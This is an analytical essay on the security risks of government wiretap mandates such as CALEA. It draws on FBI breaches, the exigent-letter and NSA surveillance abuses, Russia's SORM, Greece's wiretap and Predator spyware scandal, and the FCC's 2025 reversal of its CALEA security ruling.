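In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters said it had stolen personal data on almost all FBI agents and on job applicants. Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, points out that the FBI had warned in May that the group sometimes exaggerates. Still, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the stolen data showed which analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. A foreign service that bought or stole this data could learn who at the FBI conducts surveillance. If it also had the February records, it might work out which of those employees were assigned to its own agents.

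On 19 November hackers reportedly broke into the National Crime Information Center, a database that police nationwide use to look up outstanding warrants, fugitives and missing people. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) counts this as the FBI's second incident of the year, but it omits the February breach, so this was at least the third.

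Then on 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government agencies. The networks they entered included sensitive ones that the FBI and the CIA use. Artex automates attacks and lets hackers move quickly from one organisation to the next, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story. The story does not connect these attacks with the February breach, but the attacks make it harder to treat that breach as an isolated incident. They also suggest that hackers can reach FBI systems unrelated to wiretaps.

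### Would the lists exist without a mandate?

Google kept a database of the court orders it received, as any company in its position would. The database did not depend on CALEA, which does not cover email. In her case against CALEA, Landau cites the breach as a forerunner of Salt Typhoon. The breach is good evidence that foreign spies want records of surveillance targets, but because Google would have kept those records without an intercept mandate, it is weak evidence against such mandates.

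Even without CALEA, the FBI would also have had records that could be stolen, because federal agencies were already using pen registers before the law and had to store the results. Both breaches could therefore have happened without a mandate. Google and the FBI would still hold such records if CALEA were repealed, as long as judges kept approving surveillance.

A mandate could still make such thefts more damaging, for example by creating more records to steal. If every switch can run a tap, police can carry out more orders, and each order leaves a record. This effect is hard to find in the US figures. Wiretap numbers have risen and fallen sharply under the same law, so the demand for wiretaps seems to matter more than the capacity to run them. But those figures leave out most pen registers, the kind of surveillance that the February breach exposed.

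Automation probably matters more. Landau describes how, in the 1980s, a separate phone line ran from each tapped line to the police office. Because of CALEA's delivery requirements, an agency can receive call data from many carriers in a common format and easily put it in one searchable system. In the worked example, this raises the share of watched people who appear on the list, so the foreign service can infer more about the agents who are missing from it. Some of this would have happened anyway, because police forces computerised everything else they did in those years, and Google had put its own court orders in a database without any legal requirements for how to build one.

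The last addition is the connections over which carriers have to deliver intercepts to agencies. An intruder could get in through any of them. In the FBI's case, the intruders came through infrastructure connected in some way with an internet provider. If that infrastructure delivered intercepts to the bureau, the arrangements that carriers maintain under CALEA helped the intruders get in. If it only gave the FBI an ordinary internet connection, CALEA didn't contribute to the breach, because the FBI would need the internet under any wiretap law. The Justice Department presumably knows which it was, and that fact would help more than any other to determine how much of the February breach to blame on the mandate.

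### The agency's copy

Every successful intercept gives the government a copy that the company cannot protect, so customers' records could leak from the FBI even if their carrier's security were flawless. Arguments about intercept mandates are usually about the company's equipment, such as the switch in Athens or the wiretap systems of US carriers.

A carrier's list of surveillance targets includes orders from every agency, but only for that carrier's customers, while the FBI's list can include customers of any carrier, but only from the FBI's own cases. The FBI's list is probably more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because the FBI is responsible for catching spies in the United States.

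The FBI breach also weakens the security argument for direct connection, under which the carrier has no list of targets to leak. The agency still has to keep a list, and its copy may be the only one, leaving no carrier record to check it against if someone tampers with it.

CALEA requires carriers to protect information about wiretaps, but the FBI's own computers come under FISMA, a general law that applies equally to agencies with much less sensitive information. Lawfare argued in April 2026 that Chinese espionage groups are targeting US interception and surveillance systems and that protecting them will take "a concerted effort". The Justice Department responded to the FBI breach by setting up a working group on cyber resilience. After its own breach, Google went further and had its engineers regularly try to break into its systems from outside, which Landau says has proved very useful.

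A breach on the agency's side can also harm people who are not foreign agents. Call data on a suspect includes the numbers of relatives, doctors and anyone else who called. A judge approved collecting that data for one investigation, and most of those callers will never learn that the FBI had their numbers or that it lost them.

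## How domestic agencies have used their access to phone networks

The intruders in Athens and the hackers behind Salt Typhoon had to get into a phone network before they could misuse it, but a country's own police and intelligence services often already have access. They have it through working accounts, standing arrangements with carriers, or the power to demand help and secrecy.

Abuse by a domestic agency is stronger evidence against mandated wiretap access if the agency couldn't have got the same information just by asking carriers. By that standard, the two best-documented American abuses are weak evidence against CALEA. Russia's system, in which the security service runs the taps itself, is much stronger evidence against connecting agencies directly to phone networks.

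### The FBI's exigent letters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a phone company's fraud analyst moved into the FBI's New York office to look up calls by the hijackers and their associates. The FBI first served grand jury subpoenas for these records. Later it began using "exigent letters", in which it asked for the records at once and promised a subpoena afterwards. When the FBI set up a Communications Analysis Unit at its headquarters, staff from New York brought the practice with them.

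The Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids phone companies to give customers' records to the government, but it has exceptions. In a terrorism or espionage investigation, the FBI can demand records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter, in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a company may hand over records voluntarily.

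Many of the exigent letters met neither condition. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit issued at least 722 of them between March 2003 and November 2006, asking for records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Nearly all stated that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to federal prosecutors, but in most cases it had not, and often there was no emergency.

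Three phone companies had also placed employees in the FBI unit's office under contracts signed in 2003 and 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). The employees worked in an open-plan room with the agents, at desks with an FBI computer and a second computer connected to their own company's records. They had FBI email accounts and attended the unit's meetings and happy hours, and one kept an email folder called "TEAM USA".

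Before long, many requests were made without a letter. FBI staff asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. In what both sides called "sneak peeks", a company employee would check a number and describe the records, or invite an agent to look at the screen. One senior counterterrorism official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room". When the FBI did want a letter, company employees sometimes wrote it and gave it to an agent to sign.

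Some of these requests had nothing to do with terrorism. The FBI sought reporters' phone records in three investigations of leaks to the press. In two of them, it got the records or other details of the reporters' calls without the attorney general's approval, which its own rules required. It loaded one set of reporters' records into a database, where they stayed for more than three years.

Fine's staff also checked 37 applications to the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance and found five false statements about how the FBI had obtained phone records. The Justice Department considered the errors immaterial but told the court about them.

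In 2006, FBI officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to try to legalise a backlog of records the bureau already held. The law does not allow retroactive letters, and none of the 11 mentioned that the FBI already had the records.

All this came out because Congress, when it renewed the Patriot Act, ordered the inspector general to review national security letters. His staff came across the exigent letters during that review. The FBI had not kept copies, so the inspector general had to subpoena the phone companies, which still had 798 letters, including 76 from other FBI offices.

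The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007, when the first audit came out, and began training its staff in the law. The phone company employees had moved out of the FBI's offices by January 2008. The bureau took until April 2009 to decide what to do with records on the 4,379 numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

| FBI's decision | Phone numbers |
|---|---|
| Kept, because it found a valid subpoena or national security letter | 1,405 |
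| Kept, after it issued a new national security letter | 1,800 |
| Kept, because the request could have qualified as an emergency | 147 |
| Deleted | 739 |
| No records found | 288 |

The FBI kept the records for 76 per cent of the numbers and deleted them for 17 per cent. National security letters covered 1,104 of the 1,405 numbers in the top row, but for 946 of those numbers the FBI issued this "valid" paperwork only after it had received the records. Fine considered the review reasonable in the circumstances, but the test was lenient, because the FBI could keep improperly obtained records if it could show that it might have obtained them properly.

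After reading a draft of the audit, the FBI claimed for the first time that companies could lawfully hand over certain records without legal process or an emergency. The Justice Department's lawyers agreed that this was sometimes true. The FBI said it did not then plan to make full use of this power, but Fine urged Congress to examine it because it lacked the controls that govern national security letters.

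The FBI had to resolve hundreds of threats a year, and many of them led to urgent requests for the unit to analyse phone records. The FBI used some of the letters to investigate very serious threats. Fine thought these threats explained the pressure but did not excuse the failures, for which he held every level of the FBI partly responsible.

CALEA was irrelevant to this case because it requires carriers to be able to capture call data as calls take place. The FBI wanted stored records, which the companies kept for their own purposes and looked up in their own databases.

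However, the case casts doubt on one of the main safeguards that defenders of mandates rely on. CALEA requires a carrier employee to take part in starting a tap, and Levy and Robinson want something similar in any future scheme. In the FBI's unit, company employees carried out every search, but they did not act as a check because they sat with the agents, saw themselves as part of the same team, and worked under contracts that paid their companies to respond quickly. Requiring an employee to take part protects customers only if the employee has the independence and the instructions to refuse.

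### Warrantless surveillance by the NSA

The NSA operated on a far larger scale than the FBI's unit. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required it to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people inside the United States. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the agency to do this without a court order. His lawyers argued that the president's constitutional powers in wartime overrode the act.

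The first authorisation was so loosely worded that the NSA could have read it as covering calls between two people in the United States, according to the appendices to a report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General. A month later the White House changed the wording so that at least one person had to be abroad. The programme also collected call data and the equivalent internet data in bulk.

The evidence suggests that the NSA did not use CALEA's wiretap systems for the programme. A 2009 draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General describes what each phone company supplied, without mentioning CALEA. If the NSA had used those systems, the programme would be the best available example of a government using a wiretap mandate against its own citizens.

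Two companies sent the NSA records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, in large hourly or daily files. The companies already produced these records for billing and managing traffic. NSA analysts used them for "call chaining", which means starting from a suspect's number, finding the numbers it had been in touch with, and repeating the process with those.

The content came from "communications links they owned and operated", which suggests the cables that carry many people's traffic between exchanges and countries. A CALEA system instead isolates the communications of one of the carrier's own customers at a switch. Most of the NSA's targets were foreign phone numbers and email addresses that didn't belong to any US carrier's customers, so a CALEA system would have been a poor way to find them.

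In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described equipment that fits this account. He said AT&T had installed devices in a San Francisco building that split the light in its fibre-optic cables and sent a copy of the traffic to a locked room. The NSA also targeted a small number of phones inside the United States, and some of those taps could have run through CALEA systems, which are designed for that purpose. But the programme did not depend on CALEA systems. Three of the companies had been giving the NSA the content of calls before 2001, under older legal powers.

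The programme shows how much an agency can get from carriers that are willing to help. A defender of CALEA could fairly argue that a public law requiring a court order for each target is safer than a secret understanding between an agency and a few executives. But that does not help people whose carrier is covered by the law and also has a secret understanding with an agency.

For the first few years, hardly anyone outside the programme could restrain it. On the surveillance court, only the chief judge, a successor and one law clerk knew about it. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. The agency's general counsel said the president would not allow it sooner.

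Government lawyers provided the first real check in March 2004, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the bulk collection of internet data was illegal. The White House counsel signed the next authorisation in place of the attorney general, but within days the president withdrew that part of the programme, and the NSA stopped collecting the data on 26 March. The agency had resumed collection by July, after the surveillance court approved an order that gave it essentially the same power, with limits on which links it could use and how many people could see the data.

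After The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, one of the phone companies became uneasy about handing over call records on the president's word alone and asked for a court order requiring it to do so. The court issued one in May 2006. Again, the NSA kept essentially the same access, though under closer supervision.

The court was stricter about the content of communications. In January 2007 it accepted the government's legal theory for foreign targets but rejected it for domestic ones. The new orders required so much paperwork that the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. Congress relaxed the law that August and again in 2008. The episode is decent evidence that judges can restrain an intelligence agency, and that an agency that finds the restraint too burdensome can ask the legislature to loosen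 it.

The bulk phone records, which included the calls of Americans who were not under FBI investigation (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009), led to another confrontation. The court had allowed the collection on the condition that the NSA search the archive only for numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. After the government admitted breaking that rule, the court restated it in its *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009).

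The NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 had met the court's standard. For about six months from March 2009, the court required its own approval for each search, except in emergencies. The public learned about the bulk collection of phone records only in 2013, from Edward Snowden. A federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month by leaving the records with the phone companies.

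In both American cases the phone companies could have refused, and occasionally they hesitated. In 2003, one company gave the NSA a limited amount of email content without a court order. It stopped after seven months but continued to help when the agency acted under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. A company can refuse only where it has to do something before the agency gets the data.

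### Direct connection in Russia and India

Russian police and security services need a judge's order to listen to someone's calls, much as American ones do, but the SORM system lets them listen without going through the carrier. Each mobile operator must install interception equipment that officers control from their own remote terminal, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia [GC]* (2015) explains. The equipment must let officers manage a database of targets from that terminal and keep the data away from unauthorised people, including the operator's own employees. Operators must also store, for three years, information about all their subscribers and the services they use, and the secret services can search it remotely.

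Roman Zakharov, who edited an aviation magazine and worked for a group that monitors press freedom, sued three mobile operators over this arrangement in December 2003. A St Petersburg court dismissed his case two years later, according to Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog about the European court. He could not show that anyone had tapped his phone, and SORM's secrecy made it very hard to find out.

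The European judges heard his complaint anyway, because Russia offered people in his position no effective remedy. In December 2015 they ruled that the Russian system violated the right to respect for private life. They accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, such as preventing crime and protecting national security. But according to Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016), they saw a high risk of abuse where agencies have direct access to all mobile calls.

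The judges regarded the duty to show a court order to the phone company as an important safeguard against abuse, and Russia designed its system without it. A Russian officer must get an order but does not have to show it to anyone, so an officer is still able to start a tap without one. The technical rules also forbade the equipment to log interceptions, so a prosecutor looking for illegal taps would have had no records to search.

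The court ruled on what SORM allows and did not find that anyone had used it against Zakharov. Evidence of actual misuse is harder to find, partly because the system leaves little of it. In December 2011 a pro-Kremlin news site published recordings of opposition politician Boris Nemtsov's phone calls. Many people suspected the security services, but nobody has publicly established who made the recordings or how.

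Political wiretapping in Russia doesn't depend on SORM's direct connection to phone networks. The Soviet KGB had no trouble tapping phones, and today's government could pressure a mobile operator into tapping anyone it chose. But direct connection makes abuse much easier to hide, because no one at the operator has to know about the tap. The FBI's exigent letters came to light because phone companies had kept copies that the bureau had not. Russian operators have no comparable records because SORM doesn't require the government to send them requests.

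The judgment changed little. In 2016 Russia passed a law requiring operators to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months, which let the security services search past communications as well as intercept live ones. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and the court can no longer hear complaints about Russia's actions since September of that year.

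Carriers in India must connect their interception systems to the government's Central Monitoring System, which lets officials start a tap without asking the carrier's staff. A senior official, normally the home secretary, can order a tap without a judge's approval, and a committee of other officials reviews the order afterwards.

The Indian government defends its central system with the usual argument for connecting agencies directly to phone networks, that fewer people at the carriers learn who the targets are. The argument has some merit. In 2005 the carrier Reliance Infocomm tapped the phone of Amar Singh, a politician, because of a forged police request, and India's Supreme Court later criticised the company for missing obvious mistakes in the request. A central system would have made that forgery useless. But it would also remove the only party outside the government that could question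 a genuine order that an official had no good reason to issue.

There is little public evidence of how officials have used the Indian system, whether well or badly. As with SORM, this lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the system's main appeal is that outsiders cannot see what it does.

### The Greek phone taps exposed in 2022

The intruders of 2004–05 tapped Greek politicians illegally. A new wiretapping scandal in 2022 involved Greece's own National Intelligence Service (EYP), which had tapped a journalist and an opposition leader with formal approval. Someone had also tried to put spyware on both men's phones, and the main question in the case is whether EYP was behind that too.

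Greek law allowed EYP, the national intelligence service, to tap a phone for national security reasons with a prosecutor's approval and without a judge's. In 2020, EYP used this power against Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist who was investigating Greek banks and business. He became suspicious and complained to ADAE, the communications privacy regulator, and the tap ended the same day. At the time, ADAE could tell people after a tap ended that EYP had tapped them, if this did not endanger the tap's purpose. In March 2021, before Koukakis had received an answer, parliament removed ADAE's power to do this in national security cases.

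Greece's intelligence service, EYP, tapped Nikos Androulakis's phone in autumn 2021, while he was running for the leadership of the centre-left party PASOK. The tap became public in August 2022, and the head of EYP and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs over the scandal. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis called the tap on a political opponent a mistake and said his government had not known about it beforehand, according to the Reuters report *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (The Straits Times, 2026). He has also insisted that the tap was lawful.

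If he is right about the law, that is the more worrying possibility, because EYP could then have tapped the next leader of an opposition party without breaking any rule about who must approve a tap. Whether this counts as domestic capture depends on the reason for the tap, which the government has never made public. Greece allowed national security taps to protect the state, so if EYP tapped Androulakis because of his politics, it used the access for an unintended purpose, whoever approved the tap.

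Access through the carriers, which Greek law had required since 2005, helped with these taps. It probably was not necessary, because EYP had a prosecutor's order and could have demanded help from any carrier. A mandate mainly makes such taps quick and routine.

The carriers' involvement also made the taps easier to uncover. In December 2022 ADAE inspected the records of Cosmote, a large phone company, and confirmed that EYP had tapped another journalist and a member of the European Parliament. Further checks found taps on a serving minister and the head of the armed forces. The opposition used these findings to force a vote of no confidence in early 2023, which the government survived. The prosecutor of the Supreme Court had by then issued an opinion that ADAE had no right to make such checks.

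In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, sided with surveillance targets on one point, ruling in a case brought by Androulakis that the 2021 blanket ban on informing them of the surveillance was unconstitutional.

### The Predator spyware

The spyware was a commercial product called Predator, which infects a phone and can read what is on it. Koukakis's phone was infected with Predator, separately from the EYP tap (Dnews, *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court*, 2026). Androulakis received a message with a link that would have installed Predator, but he did not open it. Investigators later found traces of the spyware on dozens of phones.

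Predator exploits flaws in the phone's own software, so it works the same way whether or not the carrier has a wiretap system. It also collects data that no carrier can supply, such as encrypted messages after the phone has decrypted them.

Who used the spyware remains disputed. Human Rights Watch treats EYP, Greece's intelligence service, as responsible for both the taps and the spyware, but the government denies any political involvement. In 2024 the Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the case against EYP and sent four private individuals for trial on lesser charges, Maltezou and Souliotis reported for Reuters. *Υποκλοπές* (2026), from the left-wing newspaper Η Εφημερίδα των Συντακτών, accuses the government of changing its defence whenever new evidence appears.

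In February 2026 an Athens court convicted the four, including Tal Dilian, the Israeli founder of Intellexa, which sold Predator. The court sentenced each of them to more than 126 years, of which they would serve at most eight. All four deny the charges and remain free while they appeal. The court also asked prosecutors to look into more serious crimes, possibly including espionage, according to ThePrint.

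Dilian's defence is awkward for the Greek state. In March he said his company had sold the technology only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it. In July Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, said Dilian had told an Israeli court that the buyers included Greek state bodies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*. Both men have an interest in this version, since Dilian wants to shift the blame and Kesses represents people who are suing. But if Intellexa did sell only to governments, someone needs to explain which government wanted to read the phones of so many Greeks.

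Greek prosecutors have shown little interest in finding out. A serving EYP official, Giannis Papadopoulos, filed a complaint in 2026 alleging espionage, according to *Υποκλοπές* (Κοντοπούλου, 2026). *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* (Μουστάκα, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, shelved the complaint on 17 November and declined to open a new investigation. The appeal of the four convicted defendants is due in December. Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the authorities never properly investigated either the tap or the spyware.

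The Predator spyware complicates the case against mandates, because an agency that loses its access to phone networks can buy something more intrusive. The agency would have to pick its targets more carefully, since spyware is expensive and each attempt may be discovered. But it would also escape the kind of inspection ADAE carried out at Cosmote. EYP's taps left entries in a carrier's files, where a regulator could find them, while Predator left traces on the victims' own phones, which most of them had no reason to check.

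## Security tests of wiretap systems and the safeguards proposed

Defenders of intercept mandates can respond to most of the known breaches by saying that companies should have built and guarded their wiretap systems better. The strength of that argument depends on how well the available safeguards work. Outsiders have published very few tests of wiretap equipment, but these give some idea of what needs fixing.

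### What the tests found

Landau writes that in 2005 Blaze and his students at the University of Pennsylvania examined US systems that recorded calls and ran pen registers. Equipment from different manufacturers varies in its tolerances for reading the signals of a dialled number, and the researchers exploited these differences to make a pen register record the wrong number. They also made a wiretap system treat a call in progress as if nobody were on the line.

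These tricks would help a suspect evade a tap but would not let a stranger listen to anyone. They matter more for the reliability of wiretap evidence than for foreign espionage.

Landau considers a gap in the technical standard even worse. J-STD-025A, the industry standard for CALEA-compliant switches, did not require verifying the identity of whoever accessed the channels that carry call content and call data, so a carrier could comply with CALEA without doing so. Manufacturers were free to add an identity check, but the standard alone does not show how many did.

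Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, reviewed Cisco's published intercept design for internet networks in 2010. He found several flaws, the most serious of which would have let unauthorised people intercept communications. Cross worked from the specifications, so he could not tell how many carriers had left themselves open to attack. Cisco deserves some credit for publishing the design, which made his review possible.

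Dickie George, a former technical director for information assurance at the NSA, told Landau in 2011 that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Several large manufacturers had submitted switches because the Defense Department would not use them without an NSA test. This is the broadest finding, but it rests on one person's recollection. Landau does not say how many switches were tested, how severe the problems were, or whether the problems were in the wiretap function or elsewhere in the software.

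Testers find flaws in almost any large program, so the flaws found in the switches the NSA tested are less damning than they sound. But manufacturers that hoped to sell to the military had good reason to submit secure equipment, so the switches the NSA did not test were probably no safer.

Landau also met FCC staff in 2011 and asked whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, the systematic study of who might attack a system and how. She recalls that they did not understand her for most of the meeting, but near the end the engineers and lawyers told her, "Oh my God, we never thought about this." This is her recollection alone, but it fits the security rules the FCC had adopted under CALEA in 1999, which covered how carriers supervise their staff and keep records, not whether a switch could withstand an attack.

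Carriers have little commercial reason to do the testing themselves. When the FCC extended CALEA to internet calling, Landau, Blaze and Bellovin pointed out that these companies do not need wiretap software to run their business, so they are unlikely to pay for careful development. Few friendly experts see the software, and criminals and spies who found flaws in it would keep quiet about them.

### Why the risk has grown

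Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that new technology had given hackers more to attack since Congress passed CALEA, The Washington Times reported. Much of the change comes from connecting the phone network to the internet. In the early 1990s a limited number of known companies ran the network, and manufacturers built some switches assuming that only authorised people could reach them.

In 1997 a teenager in Massachusetts used the internet to break into a telephone switch that required no password and corrupted its data. The control tower at Worcester's regional airport lost its link to the main radio transmitter, and the airport closed for six hours. The incident did not involve a wiretap, but carriers were adding wiretap functions to switches under CALEA at the time. Internet calling and the emergency-call connections that Congress required for it later tied the phone network and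 the internet together much more closely.

A wiretap function can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, because more people can reach the equipment around it. A test that a switch passed in 1997 would therefore be of little use now. In written testimony quoted by Muffett, Blaze asked Congress to require rigorous, ongoing security testing, including whenever carriers introduce new services or equipment. He also wanted wiretap functions to be off by default, because carriers leave them on even where no taps are running.

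### Which safeguards would have stopped which breaches

Landau recommends requiring two people to approve access to a wiretap system, making them log in with hardware tokens, and keeping the control software as separate as possible from other applications. She also wants companies to keep attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. The Athens case suggests also keeping logs that a switch's operators cannot alter. Storing target records less centrally would address her complaint that CALEA has concentrated them.

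The table gives a rough judgement of how each would have fared, based on what is publicly known about three cases.

| Safeguard | Athens, 2004–05 | Salt Typhoon | FBI's exigent letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person activation | No effect | Might have prevented new taps, but not the theft of records | Useful only if the second person was independent |
| Hardware tokens | Might have prevented the first entry | Would have made stolen passwords less useful | No effect |
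| Separation from the rest of the network | Little effect | Probably the most useful | No effect |
| Logs the operator cannot alter | Probably earlier discovery | Would have shown what the hackers took | Probably earlier discovery |
| Continuous attack testing | Might have exposed the unused function | Probably fewer ways in | No effect |
| Less central storage | No effect | Smaller losses from each break-in | Little effect |

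Two-person activation, which requires two people to approve each wiretap, depends on the software that enforces it. The Athens intruders rewrote the switch's software and started taps without anyone's approval, so they could have bypassed this rule too. At a US carrier, the rule could stop a hacker who had stolen one employee's password from starting a tap. But to protect the records of who is being tapped, the carrier would also need to require two approvals for reading them, which would slow everyday work. In the FBI's exigent-letter unit, the second phone company employee would probably have worked beside the first and been just as willing to help.

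A hardware token is a small device that an employee needs to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. It would not stop a hacker who takes over a router through a software flaw and attacks the wiretap server from there. Nobody knows how the intruders in Athens first got in, so tokens might have kept them out. Once inside, they added their own password to the switch and could presumably have removed a token check too.

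Separating the wiretap system from the rest of the network would probably have been the most effective safeguard against Salt Typhoon. At the two victims that the FBI described, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. Without a path from those parts to the wiretap system, they would have had to find another way in. Carriers cannot isolate a wiretap system completely, though, because it has to send instructions to switches and deliver the results to agencies. In Athens, the intruders controlled the switch that contained the copying function.

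Logs can reveal intruders sooner, though they do not keep them out. The Athens switches kept their own command logs, which the intruders could turn off. If Vodafone had copied every command to a separate computer and kept the copies, it would probably have had a record of the intruders installing their software. It would later have seen suspicious gaps when they turned logging off. Someone still has to read the logs, as the FBI did in February 2026, when it noticed unusual entries and found the breach of its surveillance network.

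A log can catch misuse by a government agency only if someone outside the agency keeps it. The FBI kept no copies of its exigent letters, so the inspector general used the phone companies' copies. *CALEA II* (Adida, Anderson and colleagues, 2013), a report by twenty security specialists, raised this problem with a US proposal to put wiretap functions into the software on people's own devices. If agencies could activate the function themselves, neither the software's developer nor the network operator could log its use.

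Attack testing suits a threat like Salt Typhoon because the hackers mostly used publicly known flaws, which a competent tester looks for first. Testing might also have helped in Athens, by revealing that the copying function worked without the management system that should have controlled it. But Vodafone had no reason to test a feature it had never bought. Secrecy also makes testing and monitoring harder. Adida and colleagues point out that carriers hide wiretaps even from the employees who watch for intrusions, so those employees may not recognise an illegal tap.

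Storing court orders less centrally would not keep hackers out, but hackers would need more break-ins to collect the same number of orders. Carriers would have more places to guard, and agencies would lose some of the convenience of automation.

Blaze's proposal to leave wiretap functions off by default would not have stopped the Athens intruders, who bypassed Ericsson's digital key. But at a small exchange with no active taps, an intruder would first have to turn the function on, and someone might notice.

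A carrier that adopted all six safeguards would have been much harder for Salt Typhoon to steal from. The Athens intruders would still have been a serious problem, and so would an agency that obtained a valid order for a bad reason, as in the Greek taps exposed in 2022.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

After the first reports of Salt Typhoon, Senator Ron Wyden blamed both the carriers' lax security and the government that had required the wiretap systems, according to Techdirt's *Wyden*. He asked the FCC to write rules that would fully implement CALEA's security requirements. Landau agreed that technical requirements were needed but thought rules would not be enough without testing. She also wanted the government to use its purchasing power to press companies for better security.

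Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, chose to interpret existing law, which was quicker than making new rules. Telecompetitor's *FCC chair addresses cybersecurity, says CALEA requires network vigilance* (2024) reports that she circulated a draft ruling in December 2024 on what CALEA already required. The FCC adopted it on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration.

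The ruling concerned section 105, which allows taps in a carrier's switching premises only with lawful authorisation and an employee's involvement. The FCC read this as a duty to protect the whole network from unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions, such as limiting each employee's access, replacing default passwords, requiring stronger ones and adding a second login check. It added that a carrier that left known flaws unfixed would also fail to meet it.

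The FCC justified covering the whole network by noting that hackers can enter through office computers, customer websites or suppliers and then move to a well-protected switch. It also proposed separate rules that would have required carriers, broadcasters, satellite companies and others to write and carry out cybersecurity plans.

Three trade groups for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was by then its chairman. On 20 November 2025 the FCC rescinded the ruling and the proposed rules by two votes to one. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives three legal reasons:

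- Section 105 covers only what happens within a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling applied to the whole network.
- Courts have generally understood interception to mean capturing communications as they travel, but the ruling also covered stored data.
- The FCC can enforce rules that it makes under CALEA, but it had announced this duty without making a rule.

The FCC also called the ruling vague and rushed. The agency had issued it without asking for public comment, and the ruling applied the same requirements to every carrier regardless of size or risk. The FCC preferred voluntary cooperation and said carriers had already agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about attacks. Carr said officials had warned him the ruling would discourage such cooperation. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling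 on CALEA* (2025), the trade groups said the reversal would let companies respond to threats with the agility they needed.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, writing that "handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers" and that voluntary cooperation had not prevented Salt Typhoon. If the problem was a lack of public comment, the FCC could have asked for comments and improved the requirements, as Gomez had proposed, but her colleagues declined.

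The majority had the better legal argument. Gomez quoted section 105, including the words "switching premises", but did not explain how that section could cover the rest of a carrier's network.

The majority's practical argument was much weaker. The majority said the ruling did not respond to the nature of the threat, but acknowledged in its own order that Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". Better passwords, a second login check and prompt repairs are sensible responses to those problems. The FCC praised carriers for voluntarily adopting some of the same measures, so the two sides disagreed less about what carriers should do than about whether the FCC could and should require it.

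### What carriers must do now

The reversal leaves carriers with a narrow duty to prevent illegal interception within their switching premises. The FCC now reads section 105 as excluding stored records, whose theft may have been the most damaging part of Salt Typhoon's intrusions. Section 103 requires carriers to protect information about the government's wiretaps, and the FCC made that section's requirements enforceable in 2006, but that protection may be no better than the industry standard.

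Agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, but the FCC had not sent its reversal of the January ruling because it did not consider the reversal a rule. The GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded in July that the reversal was a rule because it applied to all carriers and set policy for the future. The GAO cannot reinstate the January ruling, but if the FCC sends the reversal to Congress, members can use a special procedure to try to overturn it.

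Another case could affect the FCC's powers over carriers' security. It concerns the agency's rules on reporting data breaches, which Gomez had cited as an example of lawful regulation that opponents wrongly called unlawful. A Sixth Circuit panel upheld the rules, but the full court agreed to reconsider that decision and scheduled arguments for 21 October 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026).

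The FCC accepts some security mandates, but it has no list for wiretap systems equivalent to the one it adopted for emergency alerts. In June 2026 it required participants in the emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, fix flaws promptly and install firewalls, as SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026) reports.

The bill that Warner and Cruz introduced in September 2026 would give a working group 18 months to write voluntary practices for carriers, Starks reports. The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would also have independent assessors certify companies that adopt the practices. Cruz argues that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. That is a fair criticism of CALEA's technical standards, but certification would do little for the customers of a carrier that does not apply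 for it.

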